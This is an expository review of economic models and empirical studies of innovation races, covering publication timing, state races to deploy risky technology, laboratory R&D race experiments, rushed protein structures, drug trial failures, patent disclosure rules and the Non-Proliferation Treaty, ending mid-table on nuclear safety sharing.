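Let h be the hazard rate at which each researcher makes a breakthrough. Let V(m) be the value of an idea that has matured for m years, discounted to the date of the breakthrough, and V′(m) the speed at which that value is growing. If h is constant, each researcher publishes when

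V′(m) / V(m) = h

The left side is the proportional gain from waiting, and the right side is the risk of preemption. Over a short time dt, waiting adds V′(m)·dt to the idea's value, but with probability h·dt the rival publishes first and the researcher loses V(m). Waiting is worthwhile until the gain equals the expected loss, h·V(m)·dt. The rival publishes at the rate h because it waits the same length of time no matter when its breakthrough comes, which delays its publication without changing the rate.

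In an example from the 2013 working paper by Bobtcheff and colleagues, publishing costs 100, and an idea is worth 100 at first and gains 5 percent a year. Researchers discount the future at 10 percent a year and take a year on average to make a breakthrough. Six months after a breakthrough, another week of work would raise V by 3.7 percent, while the rival has a 1.9 percent chance of publishing in that week. After two years, another week would add only 0.8 percent, and the risk would be the same. The gain equals the risk about 11 months after a breakthrough, so each researcher waits that long to publish. With no rival, a researcher would wait almost 14 years, and V would reach 25 instead of 4.3.

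An idea's value affects the wait only through its proportional growth. If ideas were worth ten times as much at every stage, researchers would gain ten times as much from waiting and lose ten times as much from being preempted, so they would wait just as long.

### Faster discovery and faster development

Better tools can make published work better or worse, depending on which step they speed up. If both researchers in the example made breakthroughs twice as fast, each would have more to fear from the other, and the wait would fall from 11 months to less than six. Adding a third researcher would have the same effect.

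If ideas developed faster instead, researchers would gain more from waiting at the same risk, so they would wait longer and publish better work. In the example, if ideas gained 8 percent a year instead of 5, researchers would wait only about five days longer, but a paper's value on publication, minus its cost, would rise from 4.8 to 7.8.

If breakthroughs become more frequent as a field develops, researchers publish later ideas in a less finished state. If breakthroughs become rarer, as in a field that is going out of fashion, researchers spend more time on later ideas before publishing.

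The faster of two researchers waits longer because it faces less risk of being beaten to publication. Suppose the faster one takes a year on average to make a breakthrough and the slower one takes two. After a breakthrough on the first day, both would wait equally long, somewhere between 11 and 21 months. For later breakthroughs, the faster researcher's wait rises towards 21 months and the slower one's falls towards 11. So among direct competitors, the faster researcher publishes the more finished work. Across fields, faster researchers could publish less finished work, because a field full of them is more competitive.

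Impatience can also make a researcher wait longer before submitting a paper, if hasty papers take longer to get through peer review. In another of the working paper's examples, submission secures priority, but reviewers delay less polished papers. Suppose a researcher with no rival would polish a paper for a year and then publish it immediately. With a rival and a discount rate of 10 percent, the researcher submits after 33 days, and the paper appears about two and a half years after the breakthrough. At 20 percent, the researcher submits after two months, and the paper appears in just under two years. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore expect scientists who need publications soon, such as those seeking tenure, to submit more polished papers than tenured colleagues, other things being equal.

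### When to deploy

A state that deploys a weapon too soon can harm its rival as well as itself. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a November draft marked as preliminary, study two states racing to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can deploy a version of the technology with any capability up to that level. Every period has the same steps:

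1. Both states see both knowledge levels.
2. Each chooses which version to deploy, if any, without seeing the other's choice.
3. The state with the more capable version acts first. It wins, causes a disaster or achieves nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state gets its turn. If the versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first.
4. If nobody has won or caused a disaster, each state below level 3 may move up one level, and the next period begins.

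More capable versions are more likely to win, but a state is less likely to cause a disaster with a version less capable than the best it knows how to build. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it is certain to win if it gets a turn. The next table shows what can happen when a state gets its turn. It uses the numbers behind two of the draft's charts, with the risk from a state's most capable version set at 15 percent.

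| State's knowledge level | Version deployed | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and the negative of the states' enmity if it loses. At an enmity of 0.3, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster.

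Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an action has become safer. In this model it can outweigh the direct benefit of a safety improvement. The draft's two charts show the total chance of disaster in a race that starts with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. One has an enmity of 0.3 and the other 0.6, and in both, each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level per period. Solving the model gives these results:

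| Risk from a state's most capable version | Total chance of disaster, enmity 0.3 | Total chance of disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 25 percent, neither state deploys anything at first. If the laggard catches up, both deploy a cautious version, one level below their most capable. At a risk of 18 percent, the leader deploys the cautious version immediately, and both states deploy their most capable version if the laggard catches up. At 15 percent, both deploy their most capable version from the start.

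Cutting the risk from 25 to 15 percent thus raises the total chance of disaster from 3.7 to 16 percent. Further cuts lower that chance, because the states are already as bold as they can be. But even at a risk of 6 percent, the race would still be more dangerous than at 25 percent.

At an enmity of 0.6, the same cut from 25 to 15 percent lowers the total chance of disaster from 27 to 16 percent, because the states were already deploying their most capable versions. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high. Reducing enmity never raises the total chance of disaster in the equilibrium with the lowest risk.

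Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until they can make a powerful technology much safer. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to field these weapons while substantial risks remain.

They also suggest working on the safety of a less capable version, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. This could backfire too. In the example with an enmity of 0.3 and a 25 percent risk from the most capable version, cutting the cautious version's risk from 5 to 4 percent would lead the leader to deploy it immediately instead of waiting, raising the total chance of disaster from 3.7 to 6.5 percent.

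### Why a close race can be safer

The draft's other main result is that a laggard can become less dangerous by catching up. A third chart illustrates this with slower progress, giving each state a 1 percent chance of moving up a level per period. A state's most capable version causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, and a version one level lower does so 1 percent of the time.

Suppose the level 1 version achieves nothing 86 percent of the time. A laggard at level 1 that deploys it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 understands the same version better, so it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

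At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits will very probably lose, which lowers its payoff by 0.9 compared with winning. A disaster would lower it by only 0.1 more, so an 11 percent chance of disaster reduces the expected payoff by 0.011. A 3 percent chance of winning raises it by 0.027, so the laggard takes the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the added risk of disaster reduces the expected payoff by 0.055 and the chance of winning raises it by only 0.015, so the laggard waits.

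| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a leader and a laggard | Chance of disaster when both are at level 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

The close race is far safer at high enmity but very slightly more dangerous at moderate enmity. The laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.79. If the level 1 version were slightly less effective, so that the laggard won only 1 percent of the time, it would gamble only at an enmity above about 0.94. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and its technology might work.

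In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, equally capable teams take the most risk if they can see each other's capability, because a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a lagging state that catches up learns to use the same version more safely, and neither state can guarantee a win by taking slightly more risk.

States in the model cannot share what they know, but if they could, the payoffs would give a leader a reason to do so even without a promise of restraint in return. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader's expected loss is 0.51 when it is ahead and 0.49 when the states are level, so it would do slightly better to give up its lead.

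Other countries might also help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against making this a general policy and think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy.

### Who pays for haste

When researchers publish too soon, they lose some of the credit that a better paper would have brought, and readers get less finished work, though they get it earlier. In the example where an idea gains 5 percent a year, two competing researchers produce the first paper an average of about 1.4 years after the field opens, while a lone researcher takes almost 15. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that competition makes the work less accomplished but is not necessarily wasteful for society.

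A planner might want researchers to wait longer or publish sooner. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) identifies reasons for both in a similar model of firms. Fear of preemption pushes firms to patent too early. Two other effects push them to patent too late. A firm that delays ignores the research costs its rivals pay while the race continues, and a firm that expects to leave the field ignores what others could build on its invention.

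Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and found that the best research time was 43 percent longer than the actual one. The patented seeds had only 62 percent of the social value that the best timing would have produced. Weaker patents that left room for two competing firms instead of four could raise this to 87 percent. They could not observe how quickly a new seed gains value during research, so they chose a growth rate that fitted the industry's research times and returns.

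Haste does a different kind of harm in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because a disaster hurts both states, whichever of them caused it. Without a disaster, one state wins and the other loses, and their combined payoff is the same whoever wins. Waiting itself doesn't reduce their payoffs. A planner who cared equally about both states, and expected one of them to win eventually, would therefore have them wait until one reached level 3 and could deploy safely. If both start at level 2 with an enmity of 0.3, each would then expect to lose 0.15. If both instead deploy their most capable version, with a 15 percent risk of disaster, each expects to lose 0.28.

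Each state deploys early partly because its rival might win first. A leader may also take a risk to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This second motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues found that both of their main results still hold in that case, because states still cut corners to avoid losing.

The planner's advice to wait for level 3 depends on delay having no downside. If the technology could also save lives, a planner would accept some risk to have it sooner. How much risk would depend partly on how much a disaster would harm other countries, which the model leaves out.

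## What happens when people play these races in the laboratory?

The players in these models calculate perfectly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested whether people behave that way by paying volunteers to play simplified races against each other on computers.

Kassab and Xie had 94 participants play ten races each against changing, anonymous opponents, for 470 races in all. In every round, both players choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which costs 0, 5 or 20 Canadian cents. Effort adds to a player's knowledge stock, and if both players invest, each gains an extra unit, the spillover. The first to reach 16 units wins $5, and players who reach it in the same round with equal stocks split the prize. The race involves no luck, and each player can see the other's stock and past choices.

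The long races started at (0, 0), (2, 0) or (4, 0), and the short ones at (8, 8), (10, 8) or (12, 8). Half the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones. Participants played each unequal start twice, once as leader and once as laggard.

In the Markov perfect equilibrium, players who are tied both choose full effort. When the gap is one unit, both choose at random. When it is two or more, the leader chooses low effort and the other player gives up. These choices don't depend on the distance to the finish. Two players who start at (0, 0) should therefore choose full effort for six rounds, spend $1.20 each and split the prize. A leader who starts at (2, 0) should continue alone at low effort and finish in 14 rounds, spending 70 cents in total.

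### Laggards who would not quit

Average effort followed the predicted order but not the predicted amounts:

| Position at the start of a round | Predicted effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1 (if at least two ahead) | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Laggard | 0 (if at least two behind) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The averages include rounds with a gap of one, where the equilibrium allows more effort, but the difference is also clear at wider gaps. Laggards two units behind gave up only 21 percent of the time and chose full effort 61 percent of the time. Those four units behind gave up 53 percent of the time. It took a gap of at least five before laggards nearly always did what the model predicts.

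Careless play could explain some of this, because a level player can err only by doing too little and a distant laggard only by doing too much. It does not explain the leaders' choices, because someone choosing at random would average an effort of 1, which is what a leader should choose. Leaders two units ahead chose full effort 73 percent of the time, perhaps because so many laggards were still chasing them. But leaders five or more units ahead still departed from the prediction 28 percent of the time, even though almost all their rivals had stopped.

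The laggards' persistence rarely paid off, since about 95 percent of the players who started ahead won. Kassab and Xie measured the waste as the share of a pair's best possible joint earnings that the players failed to collect:

| Starting gap | Long races: predicted loss | Long races: actual loss | Short races: predicted loss | Short races: actual loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
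| 2 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

Players who started level wasted less money than predicted, because one of them often fell behind and the race became less intense. When one started ahead, players wasted money on a contest that the model predicts would not happen.

Players also invested more after a round with a spillover. Their effort was 0.81 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, after allowing for the size of the gap. In equilibrium a past spillover should have no effect of its own, because only the present stocks matter. Kassab and Xie conclude that receiving outside knowledge encourages investment. But a spillover occurs only if both players have just invested, so the increase may partly reflect players who were already investing and continued to do so. An experiment that assigned spillovers at random could separate the two explanations.

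### Races with luck

*Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model, in which research is uncertain and leaders invest more than laggards, and found only limited support for it. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, as predicted, but players in general also invested more as they progressed, which the model does not explain. Leaders did not invest more than laggards unless the laggards were far behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader nearly unopposed.

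Kassab and Xie's results seem to contradict this because their leaders worked much harder than their laggards on average, but most of that difference comes from laggards who were far behind. Their figures imply an average effort of 1.70 for leaders and 1.40 for laggards at a gap of two, compared with 1.47 and 0.78 at a gap of four. In both experiments, laggards who were still close kept trying much harder than the theory predicts.

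The models also predict sharper changes in behaviour than people show. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the model's parameters determines whether the rivals compete at all, and whether they keep competing or one becomes entrenched as leader. The participants' strategies changed far less, and in most treatments the races tended towards an entrenched leader.

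Breitmoser and colleagues found that a quantal response equilibrium fitted this behaviour better. In such an equilibrium, players sometimes make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. They also allow for their rivals' mistakes.

This matters for Stafford and Trager's pact, because the leader in their main example gains only slightly more from keeping it than from breaking it. A player prone to mistakes that barely lower its payoff might break such a pact by accident, and the grim trigger would then end sharing permanently. The same player might also keep sharing for a while at a gap where, in the model, it should stop.

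Some changes in incentives have the predicted effect. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied how strongly firms compete in the market after innovating. Stronger competition led level players to invest more and laggards to invest less, because it gives level firms more to gain from getting ahead and laggards less to gain from catching up.

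### Sharing knowledge with a rival

Other experiments let players share what they have found. *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Incentives to Share Knowledge* (Deck and Erkal 2009, published in 2013) adapted Erkal and Minehart's multi-step race and let firms form joint research ventures. When profits were high enough to keep laggards in the race, cooperation broke down as the firms advanced. It also broke down as a monopoly became more valuable relative to sharing the market. Both results broadly match the theory.

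A simple example shows why progress can end cooperation. Suppose only the first firm to finish earns anything, and either firm is equally likely to complete the next step. A leader with five steps left and a one-step lead has a 62 percent chance of winning, which falls to 50 percent if it shares its extra step. With one step left, sharing lowers its chance from 75 to 50 percent. That loss is about twice as large, though sharing saves the rival one step of duplicated work in both cases.

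Kassab and Xie describe a similar result from Silipo's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (2005). Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Stafford and Trager's players cannot tell how close the finish is, because each discovery has the same chance of being the breakthrough. Their pact therefore avoids this cause of collapse, but a pact between real rivals would avoid it only if they were just as uncertain about how close they are.

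Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric firms, technology sharing and R&D investment*, studied players who started with different amounts of knowledge. Each pair first decided whether to share its research results, which required both players to agree, and then each player invested up to 1,000 units. In one version, the player who was behind compensated the leader for sharing.

Sharing reduced investment, as the theory predicts, since each player can rely partly on the other's work. The theory predicts that a leader will invest 780 and a laggard 314 without sharing, and that everyone will invest 226 with it. Leaders who did not share invested less than predicted, while laggards who did not share and all players who shared invested more. Someone choosing at random would average 500, so mistakes pull all these amounts towards that figure. A quantal response equilibrium again accounts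 for the pattern.

Leaders shared more often than predicted when they received no payment, and less often than predicted when they were paid. If this holds in longer races, a fee from the laggard might lead to less sharing than one would predict from the payoffs alone.

Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, separated the decision to start sharing from the decision to continue. Their 118 participants, all students at the University of Texas at Dallas, played in pairs. The player who started with more ideas first decided whether to share them. If that player shared, the two took turns. On each turn, a player had a 90 percent chance of getting a new idea and, if they got one, chose whether to share it. The match ended when a player found nothing or kept an idea secret. Players earned money from the ideas they held and from any advantage over their rival.

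With the numbers in the experiment, a leader should start sharing if it is two ideas ahead but not if it is three ahead. The results were:

| Initial stocks | Predicted to share? | Leaders who shared |
|---|---|---:|
| (2, 1) | Yes | 80% |
| (2, 0) | Yes | 79% |
| (3, 2) | Yes | 95% |
| (3, 0) | No | 64% |

The larger gap reduced sharing where the model predicted it would, but almost two thirds of leaders shared when the model predicted that none would. Participants who were generally reluctant to share did so only 37 percent of the time at the largest gap, while the most willing shared about 90 percent of the time or more at every gap. A leader was also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share when it thought its rival was 10 points more likely to reciprocate.

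The evidence for the drop at the largest gap is weaker than one would expect from the number of matches, because participants played only others in their own group and each set of stocks had just two groups. In Ganglmair and Holcomb's most cautious test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

In Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment, the initial gap did not affect how long sharing lasted once it had begun. This is encouraging for unequal partners, but it does not show that an agreement that preserves a lead would last. The leader's first move in this game eliminates the gap, while under Stafford and Trager's pact the gap remains and the leader faces the same temptation after every discovery.

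### Small stakes, short games and student players

The effect of being ahead is easier to isolate in the laboratory than among real firms, where a leader may be ahead because it is better at research. Kassab and Xie assigned the head starts and had the same people play from both positions, so differences in ability cannot explain why the leaders worked harder.

The sums involved are small, however. Ganglmair and Holcomb's payoff formula implies that a leader three ideas ahead could expect about $1.68 by keeping them and $1.58 by sharing, if its rival always reciprocated. Sharing when the model favored keeping therefore cost about ten cents, which many people might give up to be friendly or to keep the game going. In Kassab and Xie's long races, a laggard that started two units behind and chose full effort until it lost would be at most $1 out of pocket, which some may have thought worth paying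 for the excitement of the chase.

Larger stakes would not necessarily make people behave more as the models predict. Brüggemann and Bizer (2016), in *Laboratory experiments in innovation research*, note that experiments that varied the stakes have had mixed results. A government with much to lose might calculate more carefully than a student in an experiment, or it might be too frightened of losing to quit a hopeless race.

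The games are also short. Kassab and Xie's sessions took about two hours, including 45 minutes of instructions and a quiz, and players learned as they played. Excluding gaps of one, players in sessions that began with the long races followed the equilibrium 44 percent of the time in the first half and 52 percent in the second. In sessions that began with the short races, the figure rose from 50 to 68 percent. A drug company that enters many patent races may have had similar practice. A state racing for a decisive weapon may get only one attempt, so the players' early mistakes could be a better guide to its behaviour than their later play. But a state also has years to think and can hire advisers.

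Brüggemann and Bizer consider students acceptable for testing a theory, but suggest that researchers or entrepreneurs may be more suitable for some questions about innovation. If students who know all the payoffs do not follow a model, there is reason to doubt its account of how people reason. Firms and states may behave differently even when students do follow the model, because groups make their decisions and they usually know who their rivals are.

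The players in these experiments also do not face the dangers that matter most in a race between states. In Kassab and Xie's game, the loser pays for its own research but the winner does not harm it, and no accident can hurt both sides. An experiment that added both kinds of loss and let a laggard offer to stop its research in return for the leader's knowledge would test Stafford and Trager's pact much more closely.

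## Does the record of science, industry and nuclear technology bear the models out?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign head starts or observe what each rival knows, so they have looked for fields in which part of a race leaves a public record, such as the date of a scientific result or the end of a drug trial. Each study below tests only part of a model, because none follows a discovery from research through transfer to the rival's response.

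### Rushing in structural biology

In models of publication races, fear of preemption makes researchers publish sooner and leave their work less finished. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in *Race to the Bottom* using structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Structural biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with dates and standard measures of how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. These measures allow a comparison of the quality of two results without judging how interesting they are.

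The data cover 20,434 proteins whose structures researchers deposited for the first time between 1993 and 2018. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each one, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They called this prediction the project's potential, and compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th.

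In ordinary laboratories, high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve two teams racing for the same structure, from a baseline of about 6 percent. Researchers finished these projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. That difference is roughly 0.4 ångströms in resolution, the finest detail visible in the data. The average structure has a resolution of 2.2 ångströms, and drug designers need about 2.5 or lower. More than a third of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss that limit.

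In the model by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, if two ideas grow in value at the same proportional rate, the more valuable one is not published any sooner. Hill and Stein added a step in which researchers choose how much effort to put into starting a project. More valuable projects then attract more rivals, so researchers publish them sooner.

Important proteins might also be harder to solve well. Controlling for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein's more persuasive test uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other researchers, so they had less reason to worry about losing credit. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the quality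 of their structures should have fallen just as much for important proteins.

The estimates imply the following changes as a project's potential rises from low to high:

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

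Competition therefore seems to account for more than half of the fall in quality. The smaller fall among the structural genomics groups may mean that important proteins are somewhat harder to solve. It may also mean that these researchers care a little about priority, in which case the true effect of competition is larger than 0.39. The comparison would be misleading if difficulty affected the two kinds of team differently, which is possible because the structural genomics groups tended to work on smaller and less-studied proteins.

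Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists, in an experiment, to imagine a project with promising early results. Those who read that another team was very probably working on it expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. In a larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers, the prospect of a rival shortened the planned time in every field, from ecology to optics. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and they might act differently in practice. But each person read a randomly assigned version, so the difficulty of the project cannot explain the result.

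The structural biologists surveyed put the chance of a rival at 57 percent even for a project headed for a middling journal, but the archive shows races for only 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories. Some rivals give up without leaving a trace, and the survey asked about a looser kind of rivalry, which could explain part of the gap. Researchers may also overestimate the threat. In the models, how long a researcher waits depends on the perceived risk, so overestimating it would shorten the wait.

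Publishing less-finished work sooner need not be a loss if others can build on it, but in structural biology they often can't, because improving a structure usually requires a new experiment. Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, though the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. If a hurried team spent six months on a poor structure and another team then spent a year replacing it with a good one, the good structure would have taken 18 months of work, compared with 12 for a careful team that produced it the first time.

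Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. The higher figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, but only about 20,400 of them came from teams that were not racing the first team and improved on its work. Researchers also solve a protein's structure again for other reasons, such as to see how a drug binds to it. The lower figure is therefore a more believable estimate of what rushing has cost.

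### Learning from a rival's failed drug

When a rival's project fails, a firm has one fewer competitor but may also learn that its own project is likely to fail. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect is stronger in the drug industry. He followed about 10,600 projects, each testing one drug against one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

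For each project, Krieger recorded when rivals abandoned drugs in phase II or III, and whether those drugs were for the same disease and used the same mechanism (acted on the same biological target in the same way). He then compared how often firms dropped projects in the six months after such news with how often they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, when there had been no such news.

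| Rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project |
|---|---:|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

So firms learn from each other's failures, as they do in models where either all rival projects are feasible or none are. But most firms carried on even after the most relevant kind of failure, when the share of projects dropped per quarter rose from an average of 1.2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

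A well-known case came after the period Krieger studied. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own.

Other results fit the idea that firms weigh a rival's news against what they already know. Firms with drugs in phase III did not react to rivals' failures in phase II, presumably because they had better evidence of their own. When few other firms were developing drugs for a disease, a firm became less likely to quit after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed, but in crowded markets the loss of one competitor had no clear effect.

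Firms also seem to wait for news from other rivals. A failure in another disease raised the rate at which firms quit by 88 percent if few other firms were testing the same mechanism, but by only 16 percent if many were. A firm with many such rivals can expect more results soon, so it has less reason to act on any one result.

Krieger found no increase in quitting before a rival's announcement, and firms reacted to their closest rivals' announcements within six months. This timing makes it less likely that drugs with the same mechanism just happened to fail at about the same time, without either firm learning from the other, though related trials may still finish close together. He estimates that without learning from rivals, firms would have run phase II trials for 3.7 percent longer in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

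The study reveals less about whether firms hide their dead ends, because rules and investors push drug companies to announce failures. Even so, many projects seem to disappear quietly. Of the projects that had enough time to reach an outcome, firms officially ended 37 percent within eight years, advanced 20 percent to phase III, and did neither with the remaining 43 percent. Some of these may be failures that firms kept secret, as Akcigit and Liu predicted, but a firm may also leave a project open in the hope of finding money or a partner.

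### Earlier publication and forced secrecy

The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted a patent. After a change in American law, it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) calculated in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that the change made inventions public about a year and a half earlier on average.

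In a 2022 working paper, Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with European patents on the same inventions, which the European office had published after 18 months all along. An invention's importance should have affected both patents, so a change in the American one alone probably came from the new American publication rule.

After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7 percent more often over ten years. The first few citations also came 25 to 29 percent sooner, but part of that is automatic, since inventors can rarely cite an application that is still secret. This does not affect the 14.7 percent increase, because Hegde and colleagues counted those citations from the date of publication.

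Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplication. The most closely related patents in a field became about 2 percent less similar to each other, while moderately related ones became more similar. Inventors apparently used each other's ideas more but repeated each other's work less. Applicants abandoned fewer patent applications.

The models disagree about whether such spillovers raise or lower research spending. Firms in the fields with the longest publication delays before the change had the most to learn from it. Firms raised research spending by 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra exposure, which is about 16 months of earlier publication. This supports the models in which spillovers raise research spending, at least for inventions that patents protect from copying.

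The law also let inventors who did not seek patents abroad still keep an application secret until the patent was granted. Only 8.6 percent of the successful applicants did so. Most of them therefore seem to have placed little value on secrecy, but they had already decided to patent, and a firm that values secrecy above all may never apply.

The American government did almost the opposite during the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studied more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 of those filed, that officials ordered inventors to keep secret. The applications covered subjects from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed them risked prison, and the patent office stopped examining them. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945.

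Gross found that firms with many secret applications moved their patenting into other fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been kept secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Large firms suffered less than small ones. The secrecy orders also seem to have delayed products at the chemical company Du Pont.

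Secrecy also appears to have worked as the government intended, since new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war. However, published texts cannot show what enemy spies learned.

Besides hiding information, the orders delayed the patent and could keep the product off the market, so a firm may have left a field because it could no longer earn money there. Gross also excluded the patents from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because the government kept them secret after 1945. Those patents cover the inventions most like the breakthrough in a race between states.

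The two studies support an assumption common to many of the models, that disclosure helps others build on a discovery. The public should welcome this if it wants more inventions, but a leader in a race may want to prevent it. Neither study can show when a leader would choose to disclose, because in both cases the government changed the rules.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of states with nuclear weapons could rise greatly within a decade. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries have been able to build them, but only nine have done so. They attribute part of this restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and believe its offer of civilian nuclear help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons.

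The count of nine cannot show how much the help mattered, because nobody can observe how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some states also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Others may have found the weapons too expensive or feared an attack if they tried to build them.

The treaty also differs from their model, in which the leader stops sharing after the breakthrough. Five states had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, yet the nuclear states went on sharing civilian technology for decades. One likely reason is that even the sixth state to build a bomb gains power from it, so other states can still threaten to build one after the leader has succeeded. The treaty is therefore better evidence that states can trade knowledge for restraint than it is for the model's account of when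 such a trade works.

Swango (2014), in the *International History Review*, argues that the treaty's designers did not intend assistance as a trade for restraint. If he is right, the treaty is a weaker example of leaders deliberately offering help in exchange for restraint. Whatever the designers intended, it could still have worked as a trade if states joined for the assistance and expected to lose it if they broke their promise.

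Nuclear assistance may also have helped some states towards a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states that received the most sensitive kinds of help, such as uranium enrichment plants, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that states that received aid related to nuclear fuel from the International Atomic Energy Agency were also more likely to have weapons programmes.

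Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, reached a more favourable conclusion. She found that the prospect of assistance drew states into the treaty.

An invented example shows how these findings can all be true. Suppose 20 of 40 states want nuclear technology, and 8 of those 20 would seek a bomb if nobody offered them civilian help. When help is offered, all 20 join the treaty and only 3 later seek a bomb. The other 20 states want neither the help nor a bomb. A researcher who compared the two groups would find weapons programmes in 15 percent of the states that received help and in none of the others, even though the offer had prevented five programmes. Statistical methods can allow for some differences between states, but a government's private interest in a bomb is hard to measure.

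Some assistance also came without the promise that the pact requires. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and India has never joined the treaty. The case shows that civilian help can be dangerous, but it does not show that trading help for restraint fails.

The pact still has a serious problem, because it works only if the laggard stays capable of racing, and that capability makes cheating more attractive when the laggard can hide its research. A civilian programme also gives a state trained staff and an innocent reason to buy equipment, which may make a weapons project harder for rivals to notice.

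A direct test of the pact would require data on how far each state was from a bomb when it joined, what help it received, and whether it stopped its weapons research and then resumed it when the help ended. Governments publish much of their civilian cooperation but hide their weapons research, so the most important of these data are missing.

### Sharing nuclear safety technology

Even a leader that expects no promise in return may want to make its rival's technology safer, since an accident can hurt both. An accidental nuclear explosion could start a war, which gives nuclear states a strong reason to share methods of preventing one. Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer*, found that the United States has sometimes done so and sometimes refused. He used interviews and archives to compare four cases:

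| Country | Years | Safety and security technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
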